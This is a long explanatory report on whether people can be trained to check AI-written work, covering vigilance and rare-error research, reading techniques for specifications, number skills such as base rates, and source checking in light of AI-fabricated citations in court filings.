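Checking requires sustained attention as well as knowing what to look for. In 1943, the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his test, people watched a clock hand for over two hours to detect rare irregularities in its movement, and their detection rate dropped over time. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

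Researchers call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. *Beyond detection rate* warns that a falling detection rate is ambiguous by itself because it could reflect poorer discrimination or a higher threshold for reporting.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a search task, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

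*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one; their threshold shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in threshold may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

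A higher threshold makes sense when errors are rare, unless a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as when a scan shows cancer or a bag contains a weapon.

Mind wandering may be a simpler explanation for some of the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the main cause of missed rare targets in a study of 60 people, who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. This is a little hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, since drifting attention should also reduce discrimination, but the confidence interval for discrimination is wide enough to allow a modest loss.

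Mackworth's signals were brief, while a page stays in front of the reader until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical images, so the rare-target experiments are probably a better comparison for reading. But people in a typical search experiment know what the target looks like. A false sentence may be recognisable only to someone who understands the subject, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to find.

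AI errors may not feel rare to a reader, either. Invented content, at 1.47%, is rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which appeared on 2 to 5% of trials, but almost every hospital summary had an omission. Whether readers come to expect errors may depend on whether they judge single sentences or whole documents.

The effect could even reverse without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale. When people got no feedback, they widened a category to include milder cases as its members became rarer. Overseers who seldom learn whether they were right might therefore become more suspicious as a system improves. This widening hasn't appeared reliably in visual search, and reading a summary involves both searching and judging, so it is hard to predict which way a reader's threshold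 would move.

### Practice, feedback and attention

Professional experience does not seem to protect people from the rare-error effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport security officers). If years of practice at a specific search task don't remove the effect, there is little reason to expect a short course in paying attention to help much.

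Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the ordinary search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe the result as a lower threshold that persisted into later blocks of rare-target trials. The follow-up was very short and used the same kind of task, and it does not show that anyone became better at telling targets from other items.

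The frequent targets were probably essential. In the meta-analysis, when targets were rare, feedback after every answer made the threshold shift 0.97 standard deviations larger than it was with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people are mostly told they were right to report nothing, so they become readier to report nothing again. A checker who practises on AI summaries that are nearly all sound, and is told after each one that accepting it was correct, could likewise become readier to accept the next. Feedback that summarised performance after a whole block had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on it came from one publication.

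### Teaching people how to read

Software engineers have long taught people how to find faults in documents. Before anyone builds a program, they inspect its specification, a written description of what the program must do. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes three ways of reading specifications. In ad hoc reading, inspectors rely on their own experience and interests. In checklist-based reading, they work through a list of things to check. In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document.

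Taking a viewpoint gives the inspector a task. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) explains that an inspector who reads as a tester follows a scenario and considers how to create test cases from the specification. If the specification doesn't state what should happen when a payment fails, the inspector will get stuck on that test. The inspector notices the gap because the test requires the missing information, much as a list of facts makes an omission easier for a language model to detect.

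The main experiments on perspective-based reading, listed in *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017), had mostly encouraging results. Basili and colleagues (1996) found it significantly more effective than other inspection techniques when professional developers reviewed requirements documents, and two replications supported the finding. In an experiment with 50 trained students, Miller and colleagues found it more effective than checklists at detecting errors in specifications written in ordinary language.

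Structure alone is not enough. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found that neither checklists nor ad hoc reading had an advantage in faults detected, effort or false positives. It recommends further tests with professionals and larger programs. A checklist may help little if its items are too general to direct the reader to a particular place. The research questions that GPT-4 wrote for the freelancers had the same weakness.

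The list of experiments gives the direction of the results but not their size. A higher count of faults could also come partly from readers reporting more of everything. And an advantage on software specifications doesn't show whether the technique transfers to a medical summary or a policy briefing, or whether people still use it months after the course.

There is less evidence for courses in general reading comprehension. In *Why higher-level reading is important*, Schuller-Zwierlein, Mangen and colleagues describe skills close to what overseers need, including spotting contradictions and continuously monitoring one's own comprehension. They argue for teaching these skills to adults as well as children, and expect them to take effort throughout life, but they don't test such teaching. They cite a link between reading texts of over 100 pages for school and higher scores on PISA, an international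 test of 15-year-olds, even after adjusting for social background. Better readers may be given longer texts, though, and teenagers' test scores are only indirect evidence about how well adults check AI work.

Schuller-Zwierlein and colleagues also cite several research reviews that found people at a disadvantage when reading on screens instead of paper, and one found that the gap had grown over 20 years. The causes are unclear, and the authors do not know whether the disadvantage applies to every device and situation. The reviews concern reading and learning, not finding errors. A colleague reading the evaluation on screen can search it for "dropped out", which may outweigh any advantage of paper, but only if they think to check whether any homes left.

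None of the training studies above tested people on AI output. The search experiments used images and similar displays, and the inspection experiments used software documents. The studies of *CARE* and *PaperTrail* did use AI text, but they gave people new tools rather than teaching them to read differently. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that perspective-based reading would help overseers find omissions.

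Such training could easily make people reject everything, because every summary leaves something out. In the audit of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues describe, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the review instructions. Trainees would first need a written standard for which omissions matter. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same details without such a standard barely agreed (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement between two graders reached 0.66 with a written standard, although that comparison used different models and items. Two clinicians who used the same standard on separate material matched its existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

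## Which number skills does a checker need, and can adults learn them?

A checker can confirm that an AI system copied a number correctly by reading the original, but a correctly copied number can still be misleading. Noticing this takes proportional reasoning, and the arithmetic is rarely harder than division. Adults can learn to use even base rates, the least intuitive part, in an hour or two. Researchers have seldom tested whether people then apply what they learned to numbers they haven't been asked about, and the best test had mixed results.

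### Five checks, in order

A checker first needs to find the denominator, the total behind a count or a percentage. Suppose an AI briefing reports that complaints about a service rose from 40 to 60 while the number of customers rose from 2,000 to 4,000. The complaint rate fell from 2% to 1.5%, but a reader who looks only at the number of complaints will conclude that the service got worse. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect. It can also make nine errors in 100 documents feel worse than one error in ten. The denominator of a percentage can be unclear too. "80% of participants improved" may refer to everyone who started or only to those who stayed to the end. If half of them left, the people who improved could be just 40% of those who started.

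Once the checker has both denominators, they convert the counts to complaints per 1,000 customers, which here gives 20 before and 15 afterwards. In the falls-prevention briefing, the count fell by 25% but the rate, calculated the same way, did not change. The time periods also have to match, since 30 complaints in a quarter is a higher rate than 100 in a year.

A change in a rate has both a relative and an absolute size. If a treatment cuts the risk of a complication from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the relative fall is 50%. The absolute fall is 0.01 percentage points, so 10,000 people would need treatment for one to avoid the complication. A fall from 40% to 36% is only 10% in relative terms but spares 400 people in every 10,000. A briefing that gives only the "50% fall" is true but incomplete, and the right response is to add the absolute figure. A checker who has learned only to distrust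 big percentages might reject the statement, which would be a false alarm.

The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence about a particular case. It matters whenever a test or an alarm sorts cases, and people often leave it out. Suppose a company's error detector flags 90% of wrong documents and 5% of right ones, and 2% of all documents are wrong. An AI-written summary tells managers that a flagged document is 90% likely to be wrong. Working through 1,000 documents gives a very different answer:

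| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong documents | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right documents | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged documents, about 27%, are wrong. The detector is still good, with a d' of about 2.9, and only 2 of the 933 documents it passes contain an error. Most of its flags are mistaken because correct documents are so common that the 5% it flags outnumber all the wrong documents. If 20% of documents were wrong, the same detector would flag 180 wrong documents and 40 correct ones per 1,000, so about 82% of the flagged documents would be wrong.

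Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, list the standard mistakes on problems of this kind. For the detector, they would look like this:

| Answer | What it actually measures |
|---|---|
| 90% (18 of 20) | the share of wrong documents that the detector flags |
| 2% (20 of 1,000) | the base rate, ignoring the flag |
| 6.7% (67 of 1,000) | the share of all documents that the detector flags |
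| 1.8% (18 of 1,000) | the share of all documents that are both wrong and flagged |

All four use the wrong denominator, because the question is about the 67 flagged documents. But in the experiment by Pighin and colleagues, many wrong answers fit none of the standard categories, so a trainer can't correct everyone's errors by explaining one mistake.

The last check is on the order of magnitude. An AI system might write that a city of 400,000 people uses 8 billion litres of water a day. Few readers can picture 8 billion litres, but dividing by the population gives 20,000 litres a person, or more than a hundred baths. That can't be right, even allowing for factories and leaking pipes. Trying other units may suggest what went wrong. If 8 billion litres were the total for a year, each person would use about 55 litres a day, which is low but not absurd, so the checker might look for an annual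 figure in the original source.

A check like this catches errors of a factor of ten or a hundred but misses an error of 10%. Still, it uses outside evidence, because the checker knows roughly how much water a person uses. The other four checks mostly test whether figures agree with one another, so the counts have to come from the original.

### Teaching base rates as counts

Combining a base rate with new evidence is called Bayesian reasoning, after Bayes' rule, the formula for doing it with probabilities. For the detector, the rule gives:

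share of flagged documents that are wrong = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The table of 1,000 documents gives the same answer in natural frequencies, which are counts that preserve the base rate. This format helps, but most people still get such problems wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved them with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. In their own study, many people who received counts converted them back into probabilities before calculating.

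That meta-analysis compared formats, so it can't show what teaching adds. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) did test teaching. One group worked through a computer tutorial on turning probabilities into natural frequencies, with the help of grids and tree diagrams. Another group learned to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. The test problems all gave probabilities, so the first group had to do the conversion themselves. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gives the share of correct answers in one of their studies:

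| Training | Before | Just after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Bayes' rule | 0% | about 65% | about 20% |

Motivation explains some of this difference. According to the review *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, people who had learned the rule kept scoring about 70% when the researchers offered a reward, and some said in interviews that they had studied again to earn it. An overseer who uses the rule every week might also remember it.

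Gigerenzer has long advocated natural frequencies, so it helps that another researcher found a similar pattern. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students one of four methods: the formula, two-by-two tables, frequency grids or frequency trees. All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer problems than the others.

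Students seem to retain very little of Bayes' rule from ordinary university teaching. A doctor in one study told the experimenter, "We have learned a formula at university, but I have forgotten it." In a later study, *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 68% of the undergraduates said they had been taught the rule, but only 12% could state it. Prior knowledge of the rule had no significant effect on how well they solved the problem, although with 91 participants the study could have missed a small effect.

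There is less evidence on working professionals. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer writes that most gynaecologists in one study learned to reason with natural frequencies in a single continuing-education session. He also writes that natural-frequency training showed no sign of the usual forgetting after three months, but this evidence comes from his study with Sedlmeier, not from the gynaecologists. As its title indicates, *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports a benefit for another profession that has to weigh uncertain evidence.

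Changing the format of the numbers may take less effort than training the reader. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students took a one-hour course on converting probabilities into natural frequencies and using them. Afterwards they did better on problems stated in probabilities, but no better than students had done before the course on problems stated in natural frequencies. An employer could therefore require every AI briefing to give counts and denominators alongside percentages. Training would still have some value, because the students also improved on problems that already used natural frequencies.

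Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of teaching. Pighin and colleagues gave 256 UK adults medical-screening problems in natural frequencies, then six practice problems the next day. One group practised on plain text without feedback. A second group saw the key numbers highlighted and was told whether each answer was right. A third group received the same feedback and watched an animation of the population splitting into groups. Nobody explained how to solve the problems.

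All three groups improved and kept most of the gain eight to ten days later. On questions about positive test results, the plain-text group went from 35% correct to 60%, then 59% at the follow-up, while the animation group went from 49% to 71%, then 66%. On questions about negative results, the plain-text group gained more. Neither the highlighting nor the animation had a consistent advantage over plain practice. Without the plain-text group for comparison, the animation group's gain of 22 percentage points on questions about positive results would have seemed to come from the animation.

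Participants also did well when they switched to the type of question they hadn't practised. This is very limited transfer, because the four new problems mirrored the old ones and had the same correct answers. The experiment doesn't contradict Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, whose tutorial taught a method, unlike these interventions. It suggests that a short course should spend much of its time on practice problems.

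### Teaching a principle instead of a procedure

The law of large numbers is a more general tool than Bayes' rule. It means that a larger random sample is likely to give a better estimate of the whole, and a checker needs it whenever an AI summary draws a strong conclusion from a few cases. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught it to adults and high-school students in about 25 minutes. The study had 347 participants, including the comparison groups.

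Some participants read an explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of red and blue gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and a third group did both. They then wrote answers to everyday problems, such as whether someone who has played two slot machines for a few minutes a day should overrule an old man who has played them for years. People with no training used statistical ideas in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% after the explanation, 54% after the examples, and 64% after both.

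The answers also got better. Among those that mentioned statistics, the share that used it properly rose from 54% without training to 71% after both kinds of training. A course that only taught people to object to small samples would probably have raised the number of statistical answers without improving them. Another group, which read a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief example, did no better than the untrained group (44%), so a reminder alone wasn't enough.

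The worked examples were all about things people can measure objectively, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries and personal impressions. Fong and colleagues warn that this transfer may not hold generally, because the test came immediately after the lesson and the subject areas were very broad. The trained participants had also read, just before the test, that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems.

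Much longer training can have large effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found such effects for graduate training in psychology and medicine in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, but an employer can't send every overseer to graduate school.

### An hour of training for forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have tested a short course over a longer period. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored a competition to predict world events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers on their team to training or to a control group. The training, which took at most an hour, mainly covered base rates, how much to revise an estimate given new evidence, averaging independent estimates, and common biases. Forecasters then chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer each year, such as whether Russia would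 test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. The trained groups' scores were 10 to 12% better than the untrained groups' in the first two years and 6 to 7% better in the last two.

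These gains are modest, but they don't seem to come only from more cautious forecasts. Chang and colleagues report that training improved both calibration and resolution. Good calibration means events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and an overconfident person can achieve it just by making every forecast less extreme. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, so it is the closest measure here to an overseer's discrimination.

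Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the start and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. They were forecasting throughout, so this shows that the benefit lasts with regular practice, but it is little evidence of whether it would last after a break. Part of the benefit may have come from practice itself, since trained people made more forecasts per question in the first and third years, and making more forecasts was associated with better accuracy.

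In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. The forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate. Using a comparison class means asking how often similar events have happened before, which is a form of base-rate check. This is a correlation and may not show that comparison classes improved accuracy, because people may have used them on questions that suited them. But it fits earlier research that Chang and colleagues review, in which teaching people to look up a comparison class reduced base-rate neglect more than warning them about the bias did.

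The volunteers were not typical workers. In the study's last two years, about two-thirds had some graduate education, and the analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Numeracy predicted accuracy in every year. Mellers and colleagues, who ran the same project, report in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that political knowledge, open-mindedness, teamwork and time spent deliberating also predicted accuracy. An hour of training helped people who already had many of these advantages, and its effect on an average office worker could be larger or smaller.

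### Solving a problem and noticing one

Participants in the natural-frequency trials knew they were solving a probability problem, and the trials measured whether they had learned a method and could use it when asked. Forecasters also had to decide which principle suited which question, but they still knew that their task was to estimate a probability. An overseer reading a briefing isn't told which number skill to use or when to use it. The figure of 8 billion litres might appear in the middle of a paragraph about the city's budget.

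Fong and colleagues showed that people are more likely to reason statistically when a problem makes the role of chance obvious. They asked people why a businesswoman who returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent is usually disappointed. A statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample, and she was probably lucky the first time. Only 5% of college students who had taken no statistics course gave this kind of answer. In another version, a man who can't read the menu chooses by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% of such students answered statistically. The pencil made them think of chance, but their statistical answers were no better than those in the first version. Even without the pencil, 80% of a group of mostly PhD-level scientists answered statistically, though they differed from the students in much besides their training.

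The same researchers then tested whether a statistics course helps people notice when statistical ideas apply outside class. They telephoned 193 men from an introductory statistics class, half in the first week of term and half in the last, supposedly for a survey of opinions about sport. No student suspected a connection with the class. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional year is partly luck, so an ordinary one tends to follow. Statistical answers rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. On a question about why early-season batting averages are so high, they rose from 50% to 70%.

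The course had no effect on two other questions. One was about tie-breakers in squash. The other asked students to criticise a study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. That task is the closest of the four to an overseer's job. Fong and colleagues could not explain why the course didn't help with it, though one question is limited evidence. Even on the rookie question, where the course did help, 63% of students who had just finished a term of statistics still explained the player's decline without mentioning chance.

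The easiest solution for employers may be to have checkers write down the denominator and the per-person rate for every figure that affects a decision, rather than rely on them to notice a problem. Like the pencil on the menu, this rule would bring the right idea to mind. Checkers following it would have caught the 25% in the falls-prevention briefing even if nobody had found it odd. This is an inference from the restaurant experiment, though, and checkers could easily end up following the rule mechanically.

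To find out whether a course improves unprompted checking, researchers would need a different kind of test. They would plant errors among the figures in an ordinary document without telling participants that the test was about numbers. Some of the correct figures should look suspicious, to distinguish people who can spot errors from people who are merely wary. Fong and colleagues did something similar in their laboratory test by including three problems in which the sample was biased but large. Anyone who objected that the sample was too small would have been raising a false alarm.

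## How do you check a source, and does teaching it work?

To check a source that an AI system cites, an overseer has to find out whether it exists, says what the system claims, is reliable, and is independent of the system. College courses have taught students to investigate who is behind a website. A short lesson for the general public had small effects, which researchers could no longer detect two weeks later. These trials are mostly about reliability, but the AI errors that courts find in legal filings are mostly sources that don't exist or don't say what the filing claims.

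### One citation, four questions

In the falls-prevention briefing, the citation for the claim about hip fractures led to a real trial that had measured balance. Suppose the colleague rejects that citation and asks the AI system for a better one. The system replies that a 2024 report by the Institute for Safer Ageing (also invented) found 30% fewer hip fractures in care homes with such a programme.

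The colleague first looks for the report in a library catalogue or on the institute's website, and finds it there with the same title, author and year. All three have to match, because an AI system can attach a real author's name to an invented title.

The next step is to open the source and look for the 30% figure. It is on page 12 and refers to hip fractures in care homes, so the AI system described it correctly. This step can take much longer when the source's claim is slightly weaker than the AI system's, for example that fractures fell only among residents who finished the programme.

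Even an accurate quotation is bad evidence if the source is bad. Nothing on the institute's website looks wrong, so the colleague searches for the institute elsewhere and finds a newspaper article reporting that the company selling the programme pays for it. The figure could still be true, but the colleague now wants better evidence before the manager relies on it.

The colleague then looks up where the institute got its figure. The footnote on page 12 cites only an AI-written digest of published trials, not care-home records. The digest comes from another AI system and may contain the same errors as the claim the colleague is checking. The trials themselves would be independent evidence, if the colleague can find them.

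| Question | Where to look | The trial that measured balance | The institute's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Catalogue or publisher's website | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say what the AI system claims? | The document itself | No | Yes |
| Is it reliable? | What others say about its authors and methods | Yes | Doubtful |
| Is it independent of the AI system? | Where its facts came from | Yes | No |

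People checking AI work can easily forget to use a source independent of AI, because an ordinary internet search may now return an AI answer. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

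### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have more reason than most people to check their sources, because the judge and the other side can look up every case they cite. Yet in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in its entry for that dispute, *Mata v. Avianca*.

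Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has a database of court decisions from around the world. It held 1,398 cases in early May 2026 and, according to Hicks, more than 2,000 by mid-November. Most involve people who represented themselves, but in October 2026 the vendor Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer, out of 1,492.

Some of Charlotin's entries involve people whose job was to judge other people's sources. For a Georgia criminal case decided in May 2026, he lists a prosecutor and a judge as AI users and records two fabricated and two misrepresented cases. The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

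Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database's total. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He states that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. In signal detection terms, it lists misses that somebody later caught. A lawyer who deletes a fake case before filing scores a hit, and one who drops a real case because it looks suspicious makes a false alarm, but courts don't write about either. The database would look the same whether lawyers had caught half of 1,000 fabricated citations or 99% of 50,000, because they would have missed 500 either way.

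The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 for all of 2025. But the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). Lawyers may have become more careful, the tools may have improved, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

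UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites work by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. These rates don't measure how many of the errors a lawyer would catch.

The database is more useful for showing what kinds of errors get through. The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors, according to Legal Reader. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Someone who only confirmed that each case existed would miss nearly half of the errors. The real share could be higher, because a court can discover a non-existent case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that a brief has misdescribed it.

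A few errors concern reliability. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Charlotin also records references to cases that a later court has overturned. Such a case exists and may say what the brief claims, but it is no longer good law.

Courts already use training as a remedy. The sanctions that Charlotin lists for April and May 2026 include orders to take four and twelve hours of continuing legal education. Pfefferkorn observes that fake citations keep appearing despite such courses on the ethical use of AI. That doesn't prove the courses fail, since nobody knows how many errors there would have been without them. Controlled trials provide better evidence, and most of them have tested training in how to judge websites.

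### How fact-checkers read

The best-known method for judging a website comes from a study by Wineburg and McGrew. They filmed fact-checkers from leading news and fact-checking organisations, and recorded their screens, as they evaluated unfamiliar websites. They compared the fact-checkers with history professors from five institutions and undergraduates at an elite university.

In *Lateral reading* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, including Wineburg, report that the professors and students tended to read vertically. They started at the top of the page, weighed up the prose, looked at the web address and perhaps clicked on the "About" page, but rarely left the site. The fact-checkers left almost immediately and opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind the site. This method, called lateral reading, led them to more accurate judgements in less time.

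The professors' results are surprising because historians evaluate documents for a living. But by reading the site closely, they could draw only on what its owners had chosen to publish. The colleague would have had the same trouble with the Institute for Safer Ageing, which was unlikely to disclose on its own pages who paid for them.

Lateral reading may not be the only reason the fact-checkers succeeded, since they may also have known more about which outlets to trust. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) caution in *Judging a text by its author* that lateral reading takes extensive knowledge, as well as search skills that many people lack. One of those skills is click restraint, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes as examining the search results carefully before choosing one, instead of relying on the first.

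Lateral reading also needs some adjustment for AI output. No author's or publisher's reputation can settle whether a particular AI answer is right, so the checker has to investigate the sources it cites or, if it cites none, look for evidence on the claim itself. A popular teaching framework called SIFT covers both: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Tracing would have exposed the balance trial.

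### Sixty-four controlled studies

Fendt and colleagues combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants and 246 measured effects. Half of the studies involved adolescents, and most took place in schools or universities. Some taught lateral reading, and the rest taught older methods, such as asking who wrote a document and why, or comparing several documents on the same subject.

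On average, the trained groups did better than the comparison groups by g = 0.42. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.42 means the average trained person scores higher than about 66% of untrained people.

The effects vary widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new effect from a similar study would be expected to fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17. Given the variation that Fendt and colleagues report, about one effect in eight would be below zero. An employer who buys a course on source checking could therefore get a large improvement, no improvement, or slightly worse results.

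Lateral reading had the highest average of the four approaches, at 0.55 across 14 studies, but its prediction interval was also wide (−0.34 to 1.44). Its advantage over the other three combined (p = 0.093) counts as significant only because Fendt and colleagues used a 10% threshold instead of the usual 5%.

The results also depend on what the studies measured:

| Outcome | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
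| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 |
| Search behaviour | 0.51 |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 |

Judging credibility is the closest of these to discrimination, and it improved least. People evidently learned the recommended way to search more readily than they learned to reach the right conclusion. Fendt and colleagues add that some studies combined search strategy and conclusion in one score, so a participant who reached the right conclusion without using the taught strategy could get the lowest mark. Such scores would exaggerate how much the teaching improved people's judgement.

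For employers, the evidence is mixed. Training had the largest average effect on people who had already graduated (0.78), but this average is based on only six effects. Training in informal settings, outside schools and universities, had an average effect of 0.31.

Fendt and colleagues conclude that publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, is unlikely in this field. Two standard tests support this conclusion. Small studies did not report significantly larger effects than large ones, and a method that fills in apparently missing studies added none. A third method reduced the average effect only slightly, to 0.36.

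The fourth test, a z-curve analysis, is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. It uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all tests run, including unreported ones, should have been significant. The estimate was 16%, with a confidence interval of 6 to 32%, whereas 51% of the effects in the meta-analysis were significant. Many unreported, unsuccessful tests would produce a gap like this. The true average may therefore be lower than 0.42, though these methods are too imprecise to show by how much.

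The meta-analysis can't show how long the benefits last. Fendt and colleagues name only three studies that tested people again after a delay, and they give no combined estimate for them.

### Two college courses and a short lesson

Breakstone and colleagues added four one-hour modules, one a week, to an online nutrition course. Students watched videos, evaluated web pages, and then watched an expert evaluate the same pages. Before and after the modules, they took a test that included a website that went against the scientific consensus on climate change, and were told they could search the internet. Only 3 of 87 students left the site to look for other sources before the modules, compared with 67 afterwards.

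Of those 67 students, 36 raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 searched elsewhere but still trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. The nutrition lessons carried over to a website about climate change, which is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Both versions of this question also used a site that deserved doubt, so a student who had merely become suspicious of everything would have doubted it too, though perhaps without finding out who funded it.

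Another course study, by Brodsky and colleagues, did have a comparison group and included trustworthy material. In a first-year civics course, 136 students had six class sessions on lateral reading plus three homework assignments, while 94 others had the usual lessons from the same instructors. The final test had four problems, and students got full marks on a problem only if they both read laterally and reached the right verdict. The trained students earned full marks on an average of 1.07 problems, compared with 0.03 for the others, but 39% of the trained students didn't earn full marks on any.

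The gap in scores overstates the difference in judgement, because students who reached the right verdict without reading laterally did not get full marks. The study also gives a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how they check. Before the course, students reported using lateral strategies between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% earned full marks on even one problem.

The results were much weaker in a trial with a representative sample of 2,666 German adults, published in July 2026 as *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*. One group learned to judge news outlets by lateral reading, and a second learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both got slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy news, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

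After two weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in discernment between the trained groups and the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, so the trained people may have kept their gain while the control group caught up, perhaps because its members had already taken the test once.

The trial found no sign that the lessons backfired. The lesson on lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources on average, and the lesson on searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones, so neither seems to have made people suspicious of everything. The effect may depend on what a lesson tells people to look at. In an online experiment with 1,336 people, lessons about warning signs within the text, such as odd formatting, made participants more sceptical of both true and false news. Lessons on consulting outside sources increased trust in true news and reduced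 belief in false news.

Neither college course graded students on how well they checked sources, so grades probably don't explain the difference between the courses and the German trial. Students did get credit for completing the work, which gave them a reason to do several hours of practice that few members of the public would do unprompted. In the civics course, students who attempted more of the homework were more likely to read laterally at the end, although the most diligent students might have done better anyway.

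The studies also measured success differently. The college tests gave credit for lateral reading itself, which hardly any student had done before, so they had plenty of room to improve. The German trial measured whether people reached better judgements, and adults can often judge a news outlet reasonably well from its reputation. In the civics course, the untrained students did no better on the second test, so taking a test twice apparently doesn't teach people to read laterally, though it could easily help them rate news.

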